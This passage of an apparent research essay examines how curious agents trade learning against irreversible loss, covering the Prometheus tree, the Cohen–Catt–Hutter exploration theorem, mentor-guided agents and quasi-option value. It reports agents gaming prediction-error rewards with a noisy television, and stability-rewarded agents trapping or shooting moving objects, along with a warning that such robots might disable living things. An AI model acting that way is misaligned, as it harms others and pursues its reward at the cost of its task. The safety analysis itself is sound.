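The planner also destroys the bone, but later than the greedy learner does. Suppose the museum has ten harmless tests instead of one, each worth 1 bit. A planner with five steps left does four of them and then saws the bone. With eleven steps or more, it does all ten and then saws. For those ten steps, it behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is to preserve the bone. A longer horizon delays the destruction but doesn't prevent it, because once the harmless tests are done, sawing the bone loses nothing the planner values.

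A planner that discounts later gains by a factor of γ per step may saw first. Scanning first is worth 1 + 2γ and sawing first is worth 2, so the planner scans first only if γ is above ½.

If harmless tests never ran out, a planner with γ above ½ would never saw the bone. With a new 1-bit test at every step, never sawing is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is more than any plan that ends with the saw. A planner might also delay sawing if it expected better instruments. But there is probably a limited number of facts to learn from a real bone, and harmless tests may be unable to uncover some of them.

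An agent that cared about both aims would need to decide how much one is worth relative to the other. After the scan, sawing gains 2 bits of learning and loses 2 bits of options. Both are measured in bits, but a bit of one isn't necessarily worth a bit of the other.

### A tree and a finger bone

In 1964, a doctoral student named Donald Currey was studying how glaciers had receded in what is now Great Basin National Park in Nevada. According to *Bristlecone Pine*, by the US National Park Service, the glaciers had influenced the growth rings of the ancient pines nearby, so the rings could show how large the glaciers used to be. Currey got permission from the Forest Service to cut down one of these pines, now called Prometheus. *How One Man Accidentally Killed the Oldest Tree Ever*, in Smithsonian Magazine, gives two accounts of why he did it. In one, his drill got stuck while he was taking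 a core sample, and he had to fell the tree to get it back. In the other, he decided he needed a full cross-section to analyze the rings.

Taking a core normally leaves a tree alive, so if the first version is true, a nearly harmless test went wrong. If the second is true, Currey judged that he couldn't learn enough from a core, just as the paleontologist can't learn the animal's age from a scan.

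Prometheus turned out to be 4,862 years old, according to EarthDate's *Older Than Methuselah*. Currey and the Forest Service discovered only after felling it that they had killed the oldest living thing then known, according to High Country News's *Why a scientist cut down the oldest living tree*. The news caused a worldwide reaction that helped bring about the national park, and the episode haunted Currey.

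Scientists did learn from the tree. *The Prometheus Story*, also by the National Park Service, says it added to climate data and to the knowledge behind carbon dating, which archaeologists use to date what they dig up. The stump is still on the mountain, and a slab is in the visitor center, where anyone can count the rings.

Unlike the paleontologist, who knows that his bone is the only one, Currey didn't know how exceptional his tree was until it was dead. An agent can therefore underestimate the options it is about to give up, because it may not yet know what makes an object valuable. Researchers have since used a model to estimate that a Chilean conifer called Gran Abuelo is 5,400 years old. The estimate is less certain than a full ring count, but they didn't have to cut the tree down to make it.

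The second case is a young hominin's finger bone from Denisova Cave in southern Siberia. The surrounding layer was 30,000 to 50,000 years old and contained a confusing mixture of tools, some typical of modern humans and others of an earlier period. In 2010, researchers sequenced DNA from the bone. *Ancient DNA studies* reports that it came from a group, now called the Denisovans, that was more closely related to Neanderthals than to modern humans but had a separate history from both.

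To extract DNA, a laboratory usually has to grind some of the bone into powder, which destroys the shape of that part. *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping* includes this bone among the specimens whose shape can test a profile of Denisovan anatomy worked out from genetic data. Two jaws have already confirmed nine out of ten of the profile's predictions about jaws. A laboratory that ground up such a bone without recording its shape would make the greedy learner's mistake, because it would learn the DNA sequence but lose evidence that could help interpret it.

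### One of many, or the only one

Factories routinely destroy some products to find out whether the rest are good. Suppose a ship carries a box of 100 emergency flares. Half of the factory's batches are good, meaning every flare lights, and half are bad, meaning each flare has an even chance of lighting. Θ is whether the box came from a good batch.

Trying to light a flare is then just like tossing the coin from the pocket, with a lit flare in place of heads. The crew can therefore learn almost everything about the batch by testing ten flares, and 90 are left. If we count each number of flares the crew could fire as one option, and assume they all light, the test lowers the crew's options only from 6.66 bits to 6.51.

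With only one flare in the box, the crew can learn at most 0.311 bits about the batch by firing it. Firing it reduces the crew's options from 1 bit to 0 and leaves no other flare on board that the result could apply to.

Copies can remove the conflict between learning and keeping options open. If the paleontologist had a second bone from the same animal, he could scan the first for the crack and saw the second to find the age. He would learn all 3 bits and still have a whole bone with its four uses.

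This only works for facts that the copies share. Each toss of the coin was partly noise, and whether a flare from a bad batch lights depends on that flare alone. The trees near Prometheus had grown through many of the same years, so they could probably have supplied much of the same climate record, but no other tree could have shown how old Prometheus was.

### When the agent is the only specimen

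An agent exploring a dangerous world usually has no backup copies of itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this is a serious problem for any agent guaranteed to learn to act well eventually. The agents in their theorem explore in order to find reward.

The theorem concerns strong asymptotic optimality, one of two standards that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent with policy π meets it if, in every environment that a computer program could generate,

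V*(h) − Vπ(h) → 0 with probability 1

as its history h grows longer. Vπ(h) is the value of the agent's policy, meaning the discounted average of its future rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. V*(h) is the value of the best policy for an agent with the same history. The weak version of the standard requires only that the gap, averaged over the agent's life so far, shrinks to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter showed that an agent that never acts at random can't meet the strong standard under any reasonable discounting. Inq avoids this limit by exploring at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, for example, explores more and more rarely but never stops for good.

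The standard compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so past mistakes don't count against it. Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on Inq that an agent could destroy itself on the first step, never receive reward again, and still meet the standard, because no policy could do better from there.

A stricter standard would limit regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got by acting optimally from the start. But no agent can guarantee low regret in a world with traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, explains why with two possible worlds. In one, the left door leads to a point at every step forever and the right door to nothing forever. In the other, the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses first, in one of the two worlds it misses out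 on a point at every step from then on.

Cohen and colleagues show that even the seemingly modest standard of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven, is that the agent can never reach a position from which its value approaches 1. The agent may get the maximum reward any number of times, but it can never reach a point after which it gets that reward almost all the time. Without this assumption, an agent might find near-perfect rewards and have no reason to keep exploring.

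### Why such an agent has to try everything

In one hypothetical world, a lever does nothing, and the agent has pulled it 99 times. A second world is identical except that the 100th pull brings the maximum reward at every step from then on. A computer program could generate the second world too, so the agent has to do well in it.

If the agent never pulled the lever again, it would see and do the same things in both worlds. In the second world this would be a permanent mistake and the agent would fail the standard, because one more pull would be worth 1 and it would keep getting less. So it has to pull the lever for the 100th time, and the same argument applies to the 101st.

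The argument also works for longer plans. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an asymptotically optimal agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation, it will, with probability 1, carry out every computable plan from that situation infinitely often. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent that kept returning to the edge of a cliff would eventually jump.

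The theorem follows easily. If the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to follow some plan that would cause a given event with probability at least ε, it will follow that plan infinitely often. The probability that the event hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

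Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, so such opportunities eventually stop coming. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program loses little by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot that couldn't possibly cause its own destruction could do very little. For agents that meet only the weak standard, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, in which the opportunities may continue but can't keep taking up a steady share of the agent's time.

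The theorem applies to any event, including sawing the bone. An asymptotically optimal agent that worked in the museum forever would eventually saw the bone, unless the bone became permanently out of reach. It would do so even if it had no interest in the animal's age, because it could never rule out that sawing the bone leads to a fortune.

Leike's thesis had already reached a similar conclusion less formally, arguing that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside.

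Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, as the robot can in a building with two-way doors. Under this assumption, an agent can safely try everything. Cohen and colleagues worry that methods designed this way will fail badly in environments where some actions can't be undone.

The theorem describes what happens over an infinite life without giving a date, so an agent could meet the standard and behave sensibly for a million years first. It also assumes that the agent must do well in every computable world, including worlds whose laws change on the 100th pull of a lever. An engineer willing to rule out such worlds can build an agent that leaves the lever alone, but that agent will miss the treasure if the engineer is wrong.

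### How some agents stay out of traps

The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It weighs each possible world by its probability and may stop exploring when further exploration would lower its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI that has two buttons. One always gives half a point. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and a full point from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the second button never giving a point and ¼ to it giving one from the start, with the rest spread over later steps. The discount rate is 0.9.

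At the start, trying the second button once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent explores. If it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never give reward is then 102/103. Another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on the button and will never find out if it starts giving reward at step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in light of their theorem. But an agent like this depends heavily on its prior. Leike's thesis proves that a badly chosen prior can stop a Bayesian agent from exploring at all, as long as the agent expects its current course to keep yielding more than some small amount of reward.

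The KL agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids inescapable traps in a similar way. Inq also explores by following maximally informative plans, yet the theorem applies to it. The difference is partly due to how far ahead each agent looks. Suppose the robot with 20 unread cards stands at the edge of the dark pit, three steps from the nearest card, and is 99% sure that the pit is an inescapable trap. The KL agent looks far enough ahead to take the cards into account, so it stays out.

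Some of Inq's expeditions are only one step long, which makes them greedy choices. The robot can't reach a card in one step, so its most informative option would be to jump. Inq would do this only occasionally, but it would ignore the cards when it did.

The KL agent maximizes the information it expects to gain, so it can neglect a world it considers very unlikely. Inq can't neglect such a world because it has to do well in every computable world, including the one where the pit leads to endless reward.

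The KL agent stays out of the pit only while it has cards left to read. It would therefore leave a trap that contains something to learn until last, as the planner does with the saw.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action and watching what happens. The mentor might be a pilot if the task is flying, or a surgeon if it is surgery. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action it expects will earn the most reward.

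Mentee starts with two priors, one over what the world is like and one over how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor take over for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.

Provided that Mentee doesn't become more and more farsighted as it gets older, Cohen and colleagues prove two things with probability 1:

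- The probability that Mentee hands over control falls to zero.
- The value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and may exceed it.

Mentee's exploration dies out, as Inq's does, because both of its priors have finite entropy. As the expected gain shrinks, Mentee's predictions of what would happen if the mentor took over become accurate. If Mentee were doing worse than the mentor, it would detect this and change its behavior.

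Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where some squares gave a reward 75% of the time and each square had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a third agent that explores for information. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee also did better than its mentor, and handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

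This is encouraging, because the mentor was safe but not skilled, and Mentee worked out for itself where the rewards were. But the test was easy because the mentor knew every trap. A human mentor might not know which experiments are fatal. The proof also shows only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalized wrongly from what it had seen.

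Mentee also gives up some knowledge for safety. If the mentor never goes near the pit, Mentee may never learn what is in it, and its guarantee doesn't require it to. This restriction would hinder an agent whose only objective was to learn.

Later work looks at how much help such an agent needs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning an error that nobody can repair. But if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

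In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They object to asymptotic optimality because it counts an agent as successful once it is in a trap where all actions are equally bad. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts against the agent permanently. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

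Their agent asks the mentor for help when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has already given relevant advice. This assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. Like the test of a few flares, the method works only to the extent that the cases are similar.

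It can also take a lot of questions. If describing a situation takes n numbers, their limit on the number of questions in T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10.

An agent of this kind would ask its mentor for help before sawing the animal's only known bone, because it would never have seen a situation like this. It would then do what the mentor would do, so it would learn the animal's age only if the mentor was willing to saw the bone.

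## Learning by waiting and learning by acting

If the paleontologist saws his bone today, he can't examine it intact with a better instrument next year, so he might learn more by waiting. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is better to postpone an irreversible action because new information may arrive. Their usual example is the decision whether to develop wild land.

### A valley and a survey

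Suppose a government owns a forested valley, and there is an even chance that a tree growing there contains a valuable drug. Preserving the forest is worth 10 if the tree contains the drug and nothing if it doesn't. Clearing the valley for farmland is worth 4 in either case and is irreversible. If the government has to choose now, it should preserve the valley, because that is worth 5 on average.

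Now suppose botanists have already taken samples and will know next year whether the drug is there, whatever the government does. By waiting for their results, the government can preserve the valley if the drug is there and clear it if not. Leaving aside losses from the delay, waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, which is 2 more than deciding now.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called this kind of gain quasi-option value. If P is the value of preserving and C the value of clearing, the definition that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives for their model comes to:

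Quasi-option value = E[max(P, C)] − max(E[P], E[C])

E is the average over the survey's possible results. The government chooses after seeing the result in the first term and before seeing it in the second. The difference can't be negative, because a government that has seen the result can always ignore it.

In this example the government would have kept the forest for at least a year anyway. A survey can change what it does now if clearing is worth 6 instead of 4, and clearing a year early brings in an extra harvest worth 1. A government that goes by averages would then clear the valley now for a total of 7, since waiting seems to be worth only 6. But if it waits for the survey, it can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, so it should wait. Arrow and Fisher's remedy was to subtract the quasi-option value from the value of development, like a tax. Here the quasi-option value is 8 − 6 = 2, which reduces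 the value of clearing now from 7 to 5, below the 6 that waiting seemed to be worth.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called the same phenomenon the irreversibility effect. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible actions too often. This error does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the government in the example cares only about its average result.

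Even with this effect, an irreversible action can be the best choice. If the early harvest were worth 3, clearing the valley now would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 8, so the government should clear it now. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Ben Bernanke stated the general rule that investors should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information they expect to gain by waiting.

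Fisher shows that the valley is mathematically the same as a problem that firms face. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 10 this year, and from next year on it will sell for either 15 or 5, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth 10 + 10 ÷ 0.1 = 110, for a profit of 10. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price goes up, when its income will be worth 15 + 15 ÷ 0.1 = 165 and its profit will be 65. The expected profit from waiting is half of 65, discounted by a year, or 29.5. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable, because it will know the price next year.

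Waiting helps only if the government can learn something and can still act on it. With the original numbers, an intact valley without a survey is worth 5, and a cleared valley is worth 4 even if the survey results are very interesting. The value reaches 7 only with both an intact valley and a survey. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, likewise says that quasi-option value enters a cost-benefit analysis only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

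### Better information and more flexible positions

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, tied the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They had in mind both people who hold cash and people who delay building. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, sets out their definition, under which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, the agent can move from it to a larger set of positions. The forested valley can stay a forest or become farmland, while the cleared valley can only stay farmland. The definition is close to counting reachable states, but it also accounts for the cost of each move.

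How much flexibility is worth then depends on the survey. Suppose the botanists' test sometimes gives the wrong answer, and is equally likely to do so whether or not the drug is there. With the original values of 10, 0 and 4, the results are:

| How often the test is right | Information gain | Value of waiting | Gain over deciding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 7 | 2 |
| 90% of the time | 0.531 bits | 6.5 | 1.5 |
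| 80% of the time | 0.278 bits | 6 | 1 |
| 60% of the time | 0.029 bits | 5 | 0 |

The 60% test is worthless to the government even though it provides some information. After a negative result there is still a 40% chance that the drug is there, so preserving the forest is worth 4, at least as much as clearing it. Graham-Tomasi finds the same thing in a general model of resource use. The prospect of better information makes a planner more cautious only if different results would lead to different decisions, so it has no effect when all the possible news is good or all of it is bad.

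His example is tropical rainforest. People know the price of timber well but know much less about what a standing forest is worth. The mere prospect of better research should therefore lead them to cut less, even though the research may show that forests are worth less than they thought.

More expected learning does not always favor keeping more options open. Graham-Tomasi points out that staying flexible usually means giving something up, such as the harvest, and that the effect can fail without further assumptions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information is worth more to an agent the more flexible its position is. It fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

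### When only acting brings the answer

All of these results also assume that the information will arrive whatever the agent does. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, separately pointed out that the agent can sometimes learn only by going ahead.

Suppose the drug would be in the tree's roots, and the botanists would have to clear the valley to get enough roots for their test. Preserving the valley is worth 5 on average and clearing it is worth 4. If this is the only such valley, the government should preserve it, because by the time the government learned about the drug, there would be no forest left to preserve.

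But suppose there are n other valleys with the same tree, so that the drug is either in all of them or in none. If the government clears one, it gets 4 from that valley and can then make the right choice in each of the others, which are worth 7 apiece on average. If it preserves them all, it learns nothing and gets 5 from each:

Clear one valley: 4 + 7n

Preserve every valley: 5 + 5n

With just one other valley, the total is 11 if the government clears and 10 if it doesn't. The government loses 1 by clearing a valley it would otherwise have kept but gains 2 in every valley where it can use the result, so here the prospect of learning favors the irreversible action.

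The valleys don't have to be exactly alike. If the result from one valley held for each of the others 80% of the time, each of those would be worth 6, as in the table. The government would break even with one other valley and come out ahead with two or more. If the result held only 60% of the time, the government should never clear a valley to find out, however many others there were.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied to Freeman in *Quasi-Option Value*. They call learning independent when information arrives separately from development, and dependent when development itself produces it. They say quasi-option value is never negative under independent learning, and that Freeman had confused it with the overall advantage of preserving. For example, the valley with the early harvest worth 3 has a quasi-option value of 2, but preserving it for another year is worth 8, while clearing it is worth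 9. They concede Freeman's point about dependent learning, and say one can see without algebra that it strengthens the case for some development.

The remaining disagreement is about how often each situation occurs. Fisher and Hanemann's example of dependent learning is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they think most disputes over wild land depend on what the land is worth if left alone, and scientists can study medicinal plants without bulldozing the forest. This is plausible, but they are judging from examples and don't count cases. In a paper included in *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks* (Smith, Desvousges and Freeman, 1985), Freeman describes quasi-option value as a reason to look for every plan that could yield information. Some of those plans involve waiting and research, and others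 involve building a little and seeing how it turns out.

Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to get the answer. Freeman had assumed that any amount would do. In that case, even a government with a single valley should clear a small corner of it. Suppose the botanists need the roots from a fraction f of the valley and values are proportional to area. The cleared part is worth 4f and the rest, where the government can act on the result, is worth 7(1 − f), so the total is 7 − 3f. This is more than 5 if f is less than two-thirds. If a tenth of the valley is enough, the total is 6.7, nearly as much as with a survey that requires no clearing.

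### Information for a decision and information for its own sake

The government in these examples wants information so that it can decide better. An agent that wants only to learn has no use for the drug, the timber or the harvest. For this agent, Θ is whether the drug is there, and finding out is worth 1 bit whatever happens to the valley afterward.

If preserving the forest were worth 10 with the drug and 5 without it, the government would preserve it either way. The survey would be worth nothing to the government, but the learner would still gain its bit.

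The two also want open options for different reasons. The government needs the valley intact so that it can use the information when it comes, while the learner needs it intact only if it couldn't get the information otherwise. If the botanists already have their samples, the learner will find out about the drug even if somebody clears the valley tomorrow, so it has no reason to object. This is independent learning, the case in which the economists' argument for flexibility is safest.

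Waiting matters to the learner when clearing would destroy the evidence. Graham-Tomasi expects this to be common and people to often learn more by conserving a resource, which strengthens the case for caution. The table compares the government and the learner with an agent that wants only to keep its options open, using the original values of 10, 0 and 4.

| How the answer comes | Government | Learner | Option-keeper |
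|---|---|---|---|
| From samples already taken | Waits, then decides | Doesn't care what happens to the valley | Preserves the valley |
| From a survey next year that needs an intact forest | Waits, then decides | Waits, then doesn't care | Preserves the valley |
| Only from clearing, with one valley | Preserves the valley | Clears it | Preserves the valley |
| Only from clearing, with two valleys alike | Clears one, then decides about the other | Clears at least one | Preserves both |

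In the third row, the government behaves like the option-keeper, but only because it couldn't use what it would learn. In the fourth row, it behaves more like the learner.

### Waiting for a better instrument

The paleontologist has already scanned the bone for a healed crack. All that remains to learn is the animal's age, which would give him 2 bits of information, and for now he can learn it only by sawing the bone. If he has reason to hope for a better instrument, the bone is like the survey that needs an intact forest.

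Suppose that, with probability p, a new instrument will come out next year that can read the age without cutting the bone. It would also show which of eight equally likely diets the animal lived on, which is worth another 3 bits, so we add the diet to Θ. The instrument works only on whole bones. The paleontologist is a little impatient, so he counts each bit he learns next year as 0.9 of a bit today.

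If he saws now, he gets 2 bits. If he waits and the instrument arrives, he gets 5 bits next year. If it doesn't arrive, he can still saw the bone next year and get 2. Waiting is therefore worth:

0.9 × [5p + 2(1 − p)] = 1.8 + 2.7p

This is more than 2 when p is above about 0.07. A one-in-ten chance of the new instrument is therefore enough reason not to use the saw yet, even though he will very probably have wasted a year.

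If the chance is the same every year, so is his decision, and he goes on waiting until the instrument arrives. At one chance in ten per year, there is a 35% probability that he will still be waiting after ten years. While he waits, he takes as good care of the bone as an agent that wants to keep its options open. But if he heard that the only laboratory working on the instrument had closed, his p would drop below 0.07 and he would saw the bone, which that agent would not do.

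Waiting looks worse if the bone may not last. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that it will be destroyed in a fire or stolen. Everything he hopes to learn next year is then worth 5% less on average, and waiting is justified only if p is above about 0.11.

The calculation also assumes that engineers will build the new instrument whether or not he saws any bones. If they first have to compare scans with sawn bones to work out what the scans mean, this is another case of dependent learning, like the valley example. Someone then has to saw some bones, and a museum with many common fossils would do well to provide a few.

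### Samples and sites that people have kept for later

People sometimes leave things unstudied for this reason. In December 1972, the Apollo 17 astronauts hammered a pair of joined metal tubes into the Moon's surface and brought them back full of soil. They sealed the lower tube in a vacuum container before leaving the Moon. NASA left the upper tube unopened until 2019 and the lower one until 2022 so that later scientists could study the soil with instruments that didn't exist in 1972.

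The scientists worked in the same order as the planner who scans before he saws. They collected gas from the lower tube's container before it could escape and X-rayed the soil while it was still packed in layers. Only then did they push the soil out. They had waited about fifty years, far longer than the paleontologist would if he discounted by a factor of 0.9 a year and expected to learn nothing until the end, since a bit learned after fifty years would be worth only 0.005 of a bit today to him. An institution that holds many samples can be more patient, because it can study most of them now and lose little by setting a few aside.

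Archaeologists similarly leave some ground undug for later study. Digging destroys the arrangement of layers and objects that shows how a site formed, so nobody can dig the same ground twice. In 1956, UNESCO recommended that its member states consider leaving some sites wholly or partly untouched, so that future excavators could study them with better techniques and more knowledge. It also suggested leaving "witness" areas in several places on large sites already under excavation, so that later archaeologists could check the original findings about the layers.

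In a charter adopted in 1990, ICOMOS, an international body of conservation experts, went further and asked archaeologists who excavate a site that is in no danger to dig only part of it and leave the rest for future research. It gave priority to excavating sites threatened by building work, looting or decay. This fits the calculation with the fire and the thief, in which the case for waiting weakens as the chance of losing the evidence rises.

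Archaeologists have combined learning by acting with learning by waiting at the tomb of China's first emperor near Xi'an. After farmers discovered the terracotta warriors in 1974, archaeologists began to dig them up and found that the paint on many curled and flaked soon after exposure to dry air. They could hardly have learned how fragile the paint was without exposing some of it. The damage is one reason they give for leaving the emperor's burial chamber closed until they have better ways to protect its contents.

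Some laws reflect the same reasoning. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, finds an implicit understanding of option value in the National Environmental Policy Act, a US statute that gives special weight to irreversible effects. He argues that it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in. The lawmakers, like the government with the valley, wanted that information for later decisions. Archaeologists who leave a trench undug may never make a decision that depends on what is in it, so their reason for waiting is closer to the learner's.

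## What curious agents and people have done in experiments

In most experiments on curiosity, the agent can start again after a mistake. Since it can hardly lose its options or its chance to learn, it is difficult to tell which it is protecting. The type of reward also matters, because researchers call an agent curious whether they reward it for information gain, prediction error or novelty.

### Agents that avoided game over

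In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents learned without seeing the score. Their only reward was a neural network's error in predicting the main features of the next screen.

Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells an agent a game is over, because it can reveal the game's aim. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and an agent that gets a point for every step it stays alive will score well without curiosity. Without the signal, the agent counts reward from the next game as part of its future reward, so it has no reason to avoid death unless what comes next is too predictable.

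The curious agents avoided dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated as the game goes on, and running out of lives brings back the same full wall.

Curiosity therefore led to self-preservation, but only because death returned the agents to a part of the game they already knew. They kept everything they had learned when they died, and they could always play again. If each death had opened a new level, the same reward would have favored dying.

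The curious agents outscored random ones in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network summarized the screen. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could score lower than random agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often earns points because game designers are good at guiding players through a game. If so, learning and keeping options open go together in a well-designed game, as they did in the building with an unread card in every room. The reward also had the usual weakness of prediction error. In a maze with a television that the agent controlled, the agent could reward itself with unpredictable pictures without making progress through the maze.

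Another paper from the same year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), compares two ways of counting future reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms. The agent was rewarded only for novelty. One version counted only the reward it could find before the game ended, while the other kept counting into the next game. The second version found more rooms. It did better still with a discount rate of 0.999 per step than with 0.99, which extends its horizon from roughly 100 steps to roughly 1,000, and in one run it found 21 rooms. A likely reason is that an agent that expects nothing after the game ends has more to lose from a risky jump, so the chance to start again may have made the second version bolder.

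### Watching moving objects or stopping them

An agent may stay in a game to keep its options open or to keep seeing new scenes. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents with different rewards in the same three worlds, which made it easier to tell different aims apart.

The first world is a grid with two rooms, one empty and one with colored dots moving around. The larger version has five dots in a 15-by-15 grid, and the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. It can tag a dot in view, which stops the dot permanently. In the second, the agent stands in an arena where it can turn and shoot approaching monsters. In the third, it shares a large room with a bouncing box that it can freeze or pin against a wall.

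Each agent had a model that tracked where things probably were, including things out of sight. One agent's reward was state information gain, which measures how far each new image moved its beliefs from what it had predicted. Another agent, IC2, earned reward when its current beliefs resembled those it had held earlier in the episode, with a bonus that encouraged some exploration. It therefore did best in a familiar, unchanging world. Rhinehart and colleagues ran each method 150 times after training and measured how often the moving objects were in view and how many the agent stopped, caught or shot.

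| Reward | What the agent usually did | Control over the objects |
|---|---|---|
| State information gain | Found the objects and watched them | Low |
| A known and stable world (IC2) | Found the objects and stopped or shot them | High |
| Predictable camera images | Hid from the objects | Low |
| Estimated empowerment | Watched the dots and the box slightly more than a random agent did | Low |

The agent rewarded for information could gain more by leaving the objects alone. Each look at a moving dot gave it new information, as each hourly look at a changing lamp does for the robot, but looking again at a dot it had tagged would have given it none. In the arena, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in the middle of its view.

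An agent rewarded for both information and stability compromised by trapping the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the box was left some movement because this gave the agent more information.

These results separate learning from only one kind of control, imposing an outcome. If we count only whether each of the five dots is stopped or moving, an agent with enough time can bring about any of 32 patterns at the start, which gives it 5 bits of options. After it has tagged all five, it has 0 bits. The agents with the highest control scores had therefore used up the most options. Only the empowerment agent earned reward for something like having open options, and it neither stopped the objects nor watched them very much. It estimated empowerment from a single image, so it could easily miss objects that were out of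 view.

The agents that stopped objects also didn't have to be curious about how the world worked, because a separate exploration policy, rewarded for gaining information about the model, helped collect the data for it. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for stability might learn to trap or disable other robots, or living things, to remove its uncertainty about them.

### Lava, ice and two kinds of information gain

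*From Curiosity to Competence* tests information gain and empowerment in a world with more obvious dangers. The agent starts in a corner of a grid and has to get past walls and lava to reach the rest. Touching lava ends the episode. The agent can then take a shortcut over ice, where it slips at random, or a longer, more reliable route.

In the first simulation, the agent knew its position and had 10,000 steps to learn where its moves led. It discovered more of the grid when rewarded for information gain than with any other reward, but it often slipped off the ice into the lava. When rewarded for one-step empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid, avoided uncontrollable places once it recognized them, and made more discoveries per death.

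The paper attributes the deaths to a failure to distinguish pure chance from what the agent could still learn about the ice. That may be only part of the explanation. A single visit can show where a move on ordinary floor leads. Learning the odds on ice takes many visits, like learning the bias of the bent coin, so even an ideal learner would keep going back to the ice for a while.

In the second simulation, an agent called Dreamer had to learn its own description of the world from images. The paper calls Dreamer's reward information gain too, but the formula measures how much each image changes the agent's belief about the current state. This is state information gain, the kind of reward that led the agent of Rhinehart and colleagues to watch monsters. In worlds where walls moved at random, Dreamer followed the walls and explored little. The reward favored this because every wall movement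 gave Dreamer new information about the current state, although the paper treats the behavior as a failure of information gain.

Dreamer also did worse in some worlds than others when rewarded for empowerment. In predictable worlds, it settled in places far from walls and lava. In unpredictable worlds, it had to keep moving to stay in control, and it later did better on new tasks there than the agent rewarded for information. Adding or multiplying the empowerment and information rewards generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

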